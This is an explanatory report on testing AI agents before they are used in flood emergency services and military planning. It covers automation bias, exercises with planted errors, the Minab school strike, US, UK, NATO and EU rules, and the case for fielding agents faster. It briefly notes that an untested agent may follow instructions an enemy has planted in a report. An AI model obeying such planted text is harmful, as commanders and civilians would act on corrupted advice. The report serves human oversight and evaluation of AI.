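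Automation bias is probably less of a danger than some laboratory studies suggest. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the bias was weak or absent in studies that gave experts tasks from their own work. Many of the studies with strong effects used online workers who had little reason to care about the answer. The radiologists are a clear exception. Even experts may also lack the time to check in a crisis.

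### Which remedies have helped

The West Point results give some support for training, but Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little background in AI relied on it more than people with none, which suggests that a brief introduction could backfire. Their study is only weak evidence about the effect of training, because it compared different people at one time and didn't follow anyone through a course. Staff probably need practice with the particular agent's errors more than a general lecture on AI.

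*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explaining an AI's decisions doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. An explanation such as "the mill bridge is open according to current road data" gives the officer a reason to agree, but she could check the advice against the latest photograph of the bridge if the system linked to it and showed when it was taken.

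The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. If an officer can approve a route with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, the design favours approval. A service could make both equally quick and ask for the reason afterwards.

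The evidence for displaying an agent's uncertainty is less direct. The aircraft experiments included a description of how well tested the adviser was overall, but no confidence figure for each case. Such a figure would help only if it were higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and for the agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested, it was barely higher. Until tests show that an agent's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, displaying it may just make the agent's errors more persuasive.

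An officer who decides before seeing the agent's advice has an independent view to compare with it. But participants in the aircraft experiments all answered first, and some still switched from right answers to wrong ones. Because nobody saw the advice first, those experiments can't show how much answering first helped. Deciding first does leave a record of the officer's initial judgment, which evaluators can use. Since it takes time, a service might reserve it for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as closing the only road out of a valley.

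Leaving people an active part in the task may also keep them alert. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while pilots kept control over weapon release. These pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots under full automation. That supports giving people real work, but it doesn't show that the pilots would have noticed a misidentified target.

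### Testing the officer and the agent together

A test of the staff and agent as a pair has to compare how the staff alone, the agent alone, and both together perform on the same cases. If the pair does worse than the staff alone, the service shouldn't use the agent. If the pair does worse than the agent alone, the review procedure needs to change before anyone relies on it as a safeguard.

The test also needs planted errors, because reviewers may see few natural ones and nobody may notice those they miss. A flood service could take errors that the agent made in replays and put them into an exercise:

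- **A wrong recommendation**, such as a route over a closed bridge.
- **An omission**, such as a plan that never mentions a care home. The aircraft experiments couldn't measure failures of this kind.
- **An outdated source**, such as a road map from before the bridge collapsed, with a newer photograph available to anyone who asks for it.

Among the planted errors, testers should leave plenty of good advice that looks surprising. Otherwise an officer could score well by refusing anything unusual.

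When testers plant errors in an agent's proposals, the proportion of wrong proposals should stay close to the agent's real error rate. If a third are wrong, staff will soon become suspicious and catch more errors than they would on a normal shift. For an agent that makes 40 proposals a shift and gets 10% of them wrong, testers would plant about four errors.

To claim with 95% confidence that staff miss fewer than 10% of such errors, the service would need them to catch all of 29 planted errors, or 45 of 46. Testing 29 errors takes at least eight shifts, and testing 46 takes at least twelve. The errors should also be spread across many officers, because the service would learn little about the others if its best officer caught all 29.

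In tests, agents' proposals should arrive at the pace of a real emergency, in bursts, while staff also answer calls and brief their superiors. Testers can then add agents or shorten deadlines until staff start to catch a smaller share of the errors. The service should allow no more than the load just below that point. For example, if staff in a hypothetical test caught 27 of 30 errors at ten proposals an hour but 14 of 30 at twenty, the results would support using the agent only at the lower rate.

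When testers cut the link to the model, they should measure how long the staff need to rebuild their picture of the flood. They should also include a scenario in which an officer refuses the agent's proposal while a superior presses her to accept it, because authority that exists only in a manual may not hold under pressure. Kahn and colleagues note that procedures can call for personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. In that case the organisation is at fault, and training individual officers won't fix the problem.

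Clinical trials with planted errors show that the basic method works, but few have run at a realistic pace. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks. Advice that arrives while people are still gathering information could affect them differently.

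### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile struck a girls' school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. At least 175 people died, most of them children, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). The strike started a debate about AI in targeting that often conflates several claims.

| Claim | Basis | Status |
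|---|---|---|
| US forces used AI tools to sift data during the war | Statement by Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command | Confirmed by the military |
| US forces hit the school through a targeting mistake | Pentagon investigators, as reported by the New York Times | Preliminary finding |
| Palantir software that partly relies on Anthropic's Claude helped to identify potential targets | NBC News | Press report |
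| AI selected the school as a target | Question from members of Congress | Not established |

More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the defence secretary whether the military had used Maven to identify the school and, if so, whether a person had verified the target. In *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, the Iranian agency Mehr News quotes a US senator as saying that she had "no reason to believe" AI was involved in targeting in the war, but wanted to know for a fact. Her first statement is hard to reconcile with Stanley's testimony that Maven had enabled thousands of strikes. AI may have supported the wider campaign but had no part in this strike.

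According to a New York Times account relayed by Common Dreams, the school building had once belonged to the neighbouring Iranian base, which US forces were attacking. If the target record was out of date, analysts could have mistaken the school for part of the base without any AI. An AI system could have repeated the mistake, or caught it by comparing the record with recent images. A reviewer who saw only the old record would probably have approved the target with or without AI, however much time she had.

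Investigators would therefore need to know not only whether a human approved the strike, but which sources the software used, what the reviewer saw, whether she had recent images from elsewhere, and how many other targets she had to check that hour. Without a record of these facts, neither critics nor the military can show whether human control failed or was never possible.

In September, witnesses at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's congressional hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), warned that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The debate continued in November, when Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn proposed questions for lawmakers to ask about AI targeting and the protection of civilians in *Questions for Congress* (2026).

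### A proposed model of human involvement

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose a model of command called SYNTHComm (Synthesized Command and Control). Both are researchers at the US National Defense University but write in their own names. The model's levels describe what the system does, so their numbers don't match Feng and colleagues' five user roles.

| Level | What the system does | The person's role | Engagement required |
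|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data and makes recommendations | Decides directly | Interpret and validate the output |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes courses of action | Keeps primary authority but relies on the AI | Question its assumptions and logic |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Oversees and intervenes | Fixed intervention points and enforced reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Chooses and acts within defined missions | Designs and authorises in advance | Built-in ethical limits and clear accountability |
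| 5. High autonomy | Directs its own actions in complex settings | Sets strategy, away from the moment of action | Validation before use, and limits in doctrine |

In SYNTHComm, commanders would adjust the level of autonomy to the mission and its risks. The model would include mandatory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds, transparent outputs and decision logs that others can audit. Annett and Giordano argue that greater autonomy is dangerous because human engagement weakens as autonomy increases.

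Agents that propose options mostly belong at level 2. According to the model, the AI's framing at this level can influence people before they begin to deliberate, which matches the experiments. But telling an officer to "question its assumptions" is not enough for control, since the officer also needs another source and enough time to consult it. Checkpoints are not enough either. The first reviewer in the earlier example could stop at all 200 checkpoints, leave a complete log and still accept 16 of the 20 errors.

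Annett and Giordano define meaningful involvement as the ability to understand, allow, challenge or override a system's output, either when the decision is made or earlier, through the system's design. Because control through design counts, a level 5 system can qualify as under human control even though nobody can intervene in time. Such control may be acceptable for a missile-defence system whose targets engineers can define precisely, but it offers little protection in a crisis the designers didn't foresee.

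Under the model, human involvement should also be deeper when the risk is high, and the agent should have more autonomy when time is short. Both conditions apply at 02:10 on the night of the flood, and the model has no rule for which should take priority. Testing an officer and the agent together would give the county a basis for deciding. If its officers can't catch the planted errors at that pace, the county can slow the agent down, put more people on the shift or plan the evacuation without the agent, but it can't count the officer's approval as a safeguard.

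## What do current rules require, and what is the case for moving faster?

Whether an organisation has to run the tests described so far depends on which rules bind it. The most detailed US rules on military autonomy apply to weapons, and an agent that proposes options usually isn't a weapon. Civil rules cover more of the agents used in emergency services, but the EU duties most relevant to those services don't apply until December 2027.

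### Does the US weapons directive cover advice?

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, binds the US armed services, the combatant commands and the defence agencies. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it doesn't bind the Central Intelligence Agency, although the agency has played an active role in using armed drones.

The directive comes close to evaluate-before-integrate for the weapons it covers. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must undergo realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action generally also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second approval, the officials must verify that the training and displays have been shown to let commanders exercise appropriate judgment. Some weapons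 that people supervise, such as defences against incoming missiles, need the tests but not this senior review.

The directive covers only weapon systems, so it doesn't apply to an agent that plans supplies or drafts a diplomatic message. A targeting agent is harder to classify. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes functions that identify potential targets, point them out to an operator or rank them. The directive applies if engineers build such a function into an air-defence battery. If a separate agent at headquarters sends the battery a ranked list, the directive applies only if that agent is part of the weapon system. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the equipment, services and personnel they need to be self-sufficient, which the department could read as including or excluding the agent. Even if the directive applied,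 the agent would need the tests but not the senior review, because a person would still choose the target.

*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions need an update because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Under the directive, tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that failures are rare and limited, and the standard must match the harm a failure could do. The directive also tasks officials with overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but contains no numbers itself. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the old approval no longer covers it. The directive also requires monitoring for changes in data inputs and use. That could catch a change like the one in the naval agent's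 memory, which a rule based on version numbers would miss.

Outsiders can't tell how well any of this works. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has said little about which weapons have gone through the review. In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered an update to the policy within 90 days, by 3 September, but there is no public report that the department has issued it. Senator Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or restricted commanders' judgment.

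### Other rules for Pentagon AI

The order to update the directive is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It applies to AI throughout the military and intelligence agencies, so it does cover decision support. The memorandum requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" but gives no pass criteria, names no independent judge and doesn't say when an approval ends. It gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for review. They may publish the methods "where appropriate", so the public might not see them.

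Readers of the memorandum disagree about its direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from governance first to speed first. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* treats the testing clause as a departure from the administration's earlier guidance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reads the memorandum as requiring systems to be tested before deployment, monitored in use and cut off when they go wrong. The text supports all three readings because it orders both faster adoption and rigorous testing without saying which takes priority.

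One of its clauses requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help testers because a unit could keep the version it had tested until it had tested the next one.

A newer department instruction, in effect since 8 September 2026, treats AI-written code as unverified input, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must approve AI-made changes to safety-critical functions, and teams must record which models and versions they used. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that the instruction also connects operational evaluation to the automated pipelines that deliver software. The requirement for human approval doesn't extend to an agent's advice. If an AI model rewrites part of a targeting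 program, someone must review the change, but the instruction doesn't require such a review when the model recommends a target.

A government audit suggests that written principles don't guarantee practice. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed officials responsible for 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the results:

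- Six officials had identified risks in operational use.
- Four reported that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The staffing shortfall is harder to excuse. The division that helps teach the tenets had permission in 2023 to hire 10 people but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, which the GAO's review director distinguished from a binding instruction.

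### Britain and NATO

The UK Ministry of Defence's rules on "dependable AI", JSP 936, date from November 2024 and aren't limited to weapons, so they can cover an agent that only advises. They bind the ministry's own organisations and apply to suppliers through contracts. Project teams must plan testing, verification and validation for the system's whole life, and proposals with greater ethical risk need approval from more senior people. Each project must set its own pass criteria.

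NATO's revised AI strategy, adopted in July 2024, is a political commitment. It repeats the alliance's principles of responsible use, including reliability and governability, and sets the goal of an alliance-wide capacity for testing and evaluation. An ally can still field an agent that no NATO body has tested, and other allies may receive its output in a joint operation.

### Nuclear decisions

US law addresses AI in nuclear command mainly through a statement of policy. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement has no means of verification,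 and neither commitment requires anyone to test an AI system.

Both commitments concern the decision and its execution, so they do not rule out an agent that advises. An earlier US rule, in the framework that accompanied the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25, also required a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance. It also ordered a classified annex, which may or may not restore the rule. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review included the same promise to keep a human in the loop, but a later administration can drop it.

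AI is most likely to enter crisis decisions by giving advice. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit is exploring AI that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence to spot threats. Such a system might recognise that a warning came from a faulty sensor, as in several past false alarms. It might also report a test launch as an attack because it lacks the political context. If a president read that mistaken assessment and ordered a strike, both commitments to human control would still be met.

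### Civil rules

For US federal agencies, the main rule is memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It binds agencies such as FEMA, but not states or counties, and it excludes national security systems. An AI use is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. An agency must test a high-impact system before deployment, assess its impact, train its operators and monitor it. Someone in the agency who wasn't involved in development must review the assessment. If the system doesn't comply and has no waiver, the agency must stop using it.

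The memorandum sets no general pass mark. An agency could also argue that an agent's flood map was only one input among several and so not a principal basis for the evacuation.

The EU AI Act is more specific. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, fire or medical services, set the priority of dispatches, or triage emergency patients. The triage agent that ranked the gas report too low would probably count as high-risk. An agent that draws flood maps for a planning office might not, because mapping is neither dispatch nor triage.

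The Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to test them before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. A supplier therefore can't choose the pass mark after seeing the results, although it can still choose a low one. The system's design must let people understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The service that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. However, the Act doesn't require anyone to show that those people catch errors at the pace of an emergency.

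Suppliers of emergency dispatch systems normally assess their own compliance. They must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that a learning system makes after release don't count if the supplier planned for them in the first assessment. An agent might therefore accumulate weeks of memory without ever needing a new assessment.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as dispatch, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but if an army lends its planning agent to a civil flood service, the Act can apply to that use.

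### Checking every map

Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme, runs an emergency service that maps disasters on request. Angelidis and colleagues report that both the provider and an independent body check the quality of its rapid maps, including whether features are correctly located and classified. These checks cover the finished map, not the software or analyst that produced it.

Checking each map the agent makes has two advantages. The service already has quality tolerances, so nobody needs to invent a pass mark for the agent's maps. Each approval also covers only one map, so it can't go out of date when the agent's memory changes. But every map takes up a checker's time, and a check protects rescue teams only if someone finishes it before they use the map. Checking a map also doesn't show whether the agent should have mapped a different valley first.

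The table answers four questions about each rule.

| Rule | Testing before use? | Pass criteria stated? | Who judges? | Can approval lapse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, for weapon systems | In words, without numbers | Three senior officials for many autonomous weapons | Yes, after a substantial change |
| NSPM-11 | Yes | No | No one named | Not stated |
| UK JSP 936 | Yes | Each project sets its own | Ministry officials, more senior for higher risks | Review continues through the system's life |
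| NATO strategy | Encouraged | No | No one | It grants no approvals |
| US nuclear policy and US–China statement | No | No | No one | They grant no approvals |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, for high-impact AI | No general pass mark | A reviewer in the agency who didn't develop the system | Yes, if the system doesn't comply |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, for emergency dispatch and triage | The supplier must set them beforehand | Normally the supplier | Yes, after a substantial modification |
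| Copernicus checks | Of each map, not of the tool | Quality tolerances | The provider and an independent body | Each approval covers one map |

Copernicus has the clearest independent evaluator, but that evaluator assesses maps, not advice. None of the rules that govern whole systems combines a numerical pass mark with an evaluator outside the organisation that builds or uses the system.

### The case for speed

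Hegseth made the US case for moving faster in the AI Acceleration Strategy, a January 2026 memo from the Department of War. He expects military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the latest models in use within 30 days of public release. The intended users of each project in the strategy, including Agent Network, had six months to carry out a first demonstration.

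The memo lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding. A monthly board can waive requirements that aren't in statute, and Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not statute. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that such barriers are "now treated as operational risks".

Under the strategy, the department will track deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact, and will base future funding mainly on usage and impact. But a staff that consults an agent constantly and follows its advice quickly would score well on usage and cycle time even if the advice were poor. Hegseth also wants "continuous field experimentation", with AI in operators' hands and feedback within days. Such a trial becomes integration once an operator acts on the agent's output in a real operation.

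#### Falling behind an adversary

The fear of falling behind rivals is reasonable. If an opposing staff can produce a sound plan in ten minutes and a commander's own staff needs three hours, the commander may lose the battle before the test report arrives. NSPM-11 warns that competitors already use military AI with little regard for human oversight. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) adds that the previous rules made adoption harder and left troops dependent on single vendors.

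Staged use partly addresses the case for moving faster. A unit can run an agent in shadow mode or let it search and draft while testing continues, so its staff gain experience without relying on untested advice. This doesn't help a unit that needs the agent's recommendations immediately, and waiting puts that unit at a disadvantage.

The race argument also depends on the agent's advice being good enough to be an advantage. An untested agent may follow instructions that an enemy has planted in a report, and the faster staff would then act on bad advice sooner. In a nuclear confrontation, if both sides use agents to decide faster, their gains can cancel out, and each has less time to discover that a warning was false.

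Testing may not be the main cause of delay, either. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Hegseth recently issued a memo on counter-drone systems and then a corrected copy. The department's summary, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lists four barriers: authority to operate on networks, radio spectrum, weapons safety reviews and legal reviews. At least two of these, spectrum and legal review, have little to do with how well a system performs, so the department could reduce those delays without testing less.

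Some advocates of speed want more evidence, but of a different kind. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes two officials who want the military to choose which robotic systems to expand based on "competitions, exercises and combat performance". Their distrust of systems "declared ready on paper" resembles Richard and colleagues' complaint about test records. Exercises produce evidence of performance before anyone is hurt, while combat produces it afterwards, and only if someone can trace a bad outcome back to the agent.

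#### Lives lost while a useful tool waits

Delay can kill people too. Suppose a good agent would save b lives a month, while a faulty one would cost h lives a month until its users withdraw it after M months. Let p be the chance that the agent is good and T the length of the test in months. If the test always distinguishes good agents from faulty ones, then on average:

lives lost by waiting = p × b × T

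lives saved by testing = (1 − p) × h × M

In an example with invented numbers, p is 90%, b is two lives a month, h is six lives a month and T is four months. Waiting means 0.9 × 2 × 4 = 7.2 more deaths. If users would need a year to notice a fault, testing prevents the same number, 0.1 × 6 × 12 = 7.2. If they would notice within a month, testing prevents only 0.6 deaths, and the advocates of speed are right. If the service can cut the test to one month, waiting means only 1.8 more deaths, and the case for testing is much stronger.

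The formula shows why the time it takes to notice a fault matters so much. The experiments on automation bias suggest this time could be long, since even experienced radiologists often accepted wrong advice. Real tests also miss some faults, so testing saves fewer lives. Staged use reduces the loss from waiting, because a service can get part of the benefit by using the agent for low-risk tasks while the test continues.

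Advocates of speed are right that organisations notice deaths caused by using a tool more readily than deaths caused by delaying it. If an agent sends a convoy into floodwater, there will be an inquiry, but when a family drowns because no map arrived in time, nobody may ever connect their deaths to a tool that was waiting for approval. The counter-drone memo is meant to correct this bias by requiring officials to treat delay as an operational risk and give written reasons for every denial. The summary mentions no matching duty to explain approvals, and without one the memo would add a bias toward approval.

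Angelidis and colleagues reply that declining a request causes a delay of minutes, while a wrong map presented with confidence can lead to deaths. That is often true, but in a flash flood a delay of minutes can also be fatal. A service therefore needs its own estimates of both risks for each kind of task.

#### Models replaced faster than tests finish

If a test takes three months and a new model arrives every month, the approved model is always out of date. The strategy rejects models that are "months or years old". Staff would also go without any real improvements in the newer models during the delay.

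Reusable test sets save time because the slow work is collecting the cases and their correct answers. Once a flood service has prepared 300 replays, it can run them again on each new model. At 20 minutes a replay, that takes 100 machine-hours, or five hours with 20 copies running at once. Tests with staff still take many shifts, and the service has to wait for real floods to test a model in shadow mode.

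A new model that is better on average may still be worse at some tasks, as in Milletarì and Kundu's comparison, so skipping the new test would be unwise. A service can keep using the approved model while it tests the next one, if the vendor allows it.

Reusing a test on many versions of an agent makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. Suppose a supplier submits 20 versions, each of which errs on 2% of floods. Each version has a 13% chance of handling 100 floods without an error (0.98^100). If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 94%. This will happen more often as new models arrive faster. Testers should therefore keep some floods back for a final check and count every attempt.

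Narrow approvals also save time. A service that wants an agent only to find images can approve that task first, without evidence about evacuation routes. Similarly, under the counter-drone memo, officials should reuse relevant test data, grant interim or time-limited approvals where tests support low or manageable risk, and repeat a safety review only after a material change. These rules are sensible for a radar or jammer whose configuration stays fixed, but for an agent with memory, "the same configuration" would have to include what it has stored.

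#### Losing the users' trust

Deploying an agent quickly can slow its adoption if an early failure leads people to ignore its advice. An officer who has seen an agent recommend a flooded road may later reject its good routes. The West Point cadets' response to a well-tested adviser suggests that a credible test can make an agent more useful to people who would otherwise ignore it.

This reply is a weaker argument about timing than the others. Nobody knows how long distrust would last after a failure, and staff might also lose interest in a tool they hear about for years and never receive. The reply also depends on honest claims about testing.

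### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Better data would shrink some of these disagreements. A service can measure how long each test takes and how much of a delay comes from contracts or network approvals. It can also plant faults to estimate how long staff take to notice them. Whether a rival's agents give good advice is also a factual question, though intelligence agencies may not be able to answer it confidently.

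Even if everyone accepted the same numbers, people would still disagree about who should bear the risk. Faster targeting may protect a country's own soldiers while endangering civilians in another country, who have no say in the choice. People would also disagree about whether a death from a wrong recommendation counts for more than a death from delay, as many feel it does when an official approved the tool. Some would refuse any added chance of a mistaken nuclear launch, however much time an agent saved.

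Hegseth's claim that the risks of slowness outweigh those of imperfect alignment depends on how likely each harm is and how much weight it deserves. The likelihoods can be estimated, though the memo offers no estimates, but the weighting is a choice. It matters who makes that choice, because the strategy's board can waive department policy but could not waive a testing requirement that Congress had written into statute. The Council on Foreign Relations wants Congress to write the main parts of NSPM-11 into law. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* proposes safeguards in the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. A Senate panel has approved some rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

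## How could a gate be set?

A service that wants both a numerical pass mark and an outside evaluator has to design its own gate. If the service sees the test results before setting the pass mark, it can choose one the agent has already met.

### From role to signature

The county with the flood agent would start by defining the agent's role and mission envelope. It should also ask whether the task needs an agent. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for organisations that adopt agents, reserves them for tasks whose goal people can describe but whose steps they can't fix in advance. Planning a route around roads that keep flooding may justify an agent because the steps depend on which roads are open. Sounding an alarm when a river passes four metres has fixed steps, so ordinary software is the safer choice.

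Next, the county lists the ways the agent could cause harm. The playbook recommends a register of "consequential events". Each entry records why the event matters, whether anyone can reverse it, which check applies, who approves it and how to escalate a problem. The playbook defines these events as outputs with a significant impact, so the county should add omissions, such as a plan that leaves out a care home. Night-shift staff can suggest good entries because they know which mistakes nearly happened last time.

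The county then sorts the harms by severity and reversibility. With invented entries, part of the register might look like this:

| Possible harm | Severity | Can staff reverse it in time? | Rule at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A route crosses a flooded road | Deaths | Rarely, once the convoy has left | Strict error limit, and an officer checks every route |
| A plan omits a care home | Deaths | Yes, if they notice within the hour | An officer compares every plan with the register of care homes |
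| The public receives a false warning | Injuries, lost trust | Only partly, with a correction | The agent has no means of sending warnings |
| The map shows a passable road as closed | Longer journeys | Usually | Looser error limit |
| The map misplaces a garden fence | None | Yes | Testers count these errors but set no limit |

How easily a mistake can be reversed depends on when someone notices it. An officer can change a wrong route in seconds while it is on her screen, but not after thirty cars have started following it.

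The county also needs a baseline, which would normally be its present staff working without the agent. They should get the same floods, information and deadlines, and the test should use the shift that works at 02:10 rather than a full daytime team. Small differences from the baseline are weak evidence. Suppose the staff make a serious error in three of 40 replayed floods and the agent makes none. If both were equally likely to err, there would still be a 12.5% chance that all three errors fell on the staff. With five errors, the chance would be about 3%.

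The county waits until then to write down its thresholds, date them and give them to the evaluator. It should also write down what happens if the results are inconclusive, as they often are in small tests. A sensible default is for the agent to keep its current role.

The evaluator should be independent of both the supplier and the programme that wants the agent. The playbook is weak on this point. It gives responsibility for the evaluation evidence to the organisation adopting the agent, working with developers and subject experts, and the risk function comes in mainly to approve the result. People who have spent a year on a project may honestly judge a borderline failure to be a fault in the test. An independent evaluator would:

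- choose the final test cases and keep them from the supplier and the programme;
- receive the full logs, not a summary;
- earn the same fee whether the agent passes or fails;
- send its report to the fielding authority without the programme editing it.

Independent evaluators may lack local knowledge, such as that one valley loses its telephone signal whenever it rains. The county's staff can supply such details and propose cases, as long as the evaluator selects and scores the cases. Several counties could share one evaluator. A military evaluator may have to sit inside government to preserve secrecy, but it can still report to someone other than the officer whose programme depends on the result.

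Finally, the county names its fielding authority and the owner of the remaining risk. Under the playbook, a deployment owner answers for the agent's results, and a separate risk owner approves how much authority the agent gets. The two may disagree when speed conflicts with safety, and the World Economic Forum advises organisations to decide in advance who will settle such disputes. The risk owner needs the power to suspend the agent at night without calling a meeting.

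### How low must the error rate be?

For one common decision, whether staff may act on an agent's proposal without reviewing it, a threshold follows from simple arithmetic. Let p be the share of proposals that would cause a serious error if nobody checked them, and q the share that cause one after human review. Each error costs L, and the delay from each review costs d. The average cost per proposal is:

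without review: p × L

with review: q × L + d

Acting without review pays only if the first cost is lower, which means:

p − q < d / L

The left side is the share of proposals in which review prevents an error, and the right side is the loss from a review divided by the loss from an error.

In a purely illustrative flood evacuation, a wrong route does L = 1,000 units of harm and the delay from each review does d = 5, in whatever common unit the county uses. The threshold is 5/1,000, or 0.5 percentage points, so review is worthwhile if it prevents more than one error per 200 proposals.

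Suppose the agent proposes one route in each of 40 replayed floods and makes no error. At 95% confidence, its error rate could still be as high as 7.2% (1 − 0.05^(1/40)). Review might therefore be preventing errors in up to 7.2% of proposals, about 14 times the 0.5% threshold. The agent's true error rate may be much lower, but 40 floods are too few to establish that. Showing that p is below 0.5% would take 598 independent floods without an error, which would take about 200 years to collect at three large floods a year.

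The evidence therefore supports a drafting role and no more. The agent prepares a route, and the duty officer checks it against separate sources before anyone moves. How safe that is depends on the officer:

q = p × m + (1 − p) × r

Let m be the share of the agent's errors that the reviewing officer misses, and r the share of good routes that she turns into errors by refusing or changing them. If officers caught all 29 planted errors in an exercise, then with at least 90% joint confidence, m is below about 10% and p × m is at most about 0.7%. If officers also turn one good route in 100 into an error, q rises to about 1.6%. The reviewed agent would cost about 21 units per proposal, compared with up to 72 for the agent alone.

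If reviewers catch no errors and introduce none, q equals p and the formula favours dropping the review, even though the agent may be too inaccurate to use at all. Suppose the agent errs 7% of the time, while staff without it err 3% of the time but work more slowly, which adds a loss of 20 units per decision. The expected loss per decision is then 70 units for the agent without review, 75 with useless review, and 50 for the staff alone. The county should therefore compare every option with its baseline before it asks whether review is worth the delay.

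### What the formula leaves out

An average loss can hide a rare catastrophe. L would be about 1,000 if 199 of every 200 errors each caused a loss of 500 and the other caused a loss of 100,000. If one error in 100 were catastrophic instead, the average would rise to about 1,500 and the threshold would fall to 0.33 points. A test that turned up only a handful of errors could not distinguish these two cases. For the worst harms in the register, the county should therefore rely on barriers, such as withholding the agent's credentials for the warning system, instead of an estimated rate.

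The formula also adds up harm without accounting for who suffers it. Suppose one valley with outdated maps accounts for 10% of the agent's proposals. If the agent errs 8.2% of the time there and 0.2% elsewhere, its overall error rate is 1%. Most residents benefit slightly from the added speed, while those in the valley bear most of the danger. A separate threshold for each valley would reveal this disparity, though each would need its own test cases.

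Disputes about how to weigh different deaths become disputes about L and d here, and the county can try a range of values to see whether they change the decision. With d = 5, values of L from 200 to 5,000 give thresholds from 2.5 points down to 0.1. The upper limit of 7.2% exceeds all of them, so people who disagree about L can still agree to keep the review. If the upper limit fell between those thresholds, the fielding authority would have to choose a value of L and sign for it.

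The loss from delay can change the answer. In a flash flood, four minutes of review might cause a loss of 100 units instead of 5. The threshold would then be 10 points, and the same 40 floods would support acting without review, provided they included enough flash floods. This is a real argument for speed, but before accepting it, the county should compare the agent with a cheaper option, such as evacuation routes that planners approved in advance. The county should also make this decision well before a flood.

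### When approval lapses

A signature on the day of the decision covers the agent as it was then. Richard and colleagues describe the determination to field as a continuing act, in which some evidence can come only from service and each piece of evidence has a limited life. An approval should therefore list its own expiry conditions. The county's might be:

| Event | Effect on the approval | What restores it |
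|---|---|---|
| A new model version | Lapses for every task | A full replay test and a new exercise with staff |
| A new tool or data source | Lapses for tasks that use it | Replays of those tasks, including some with the source down |
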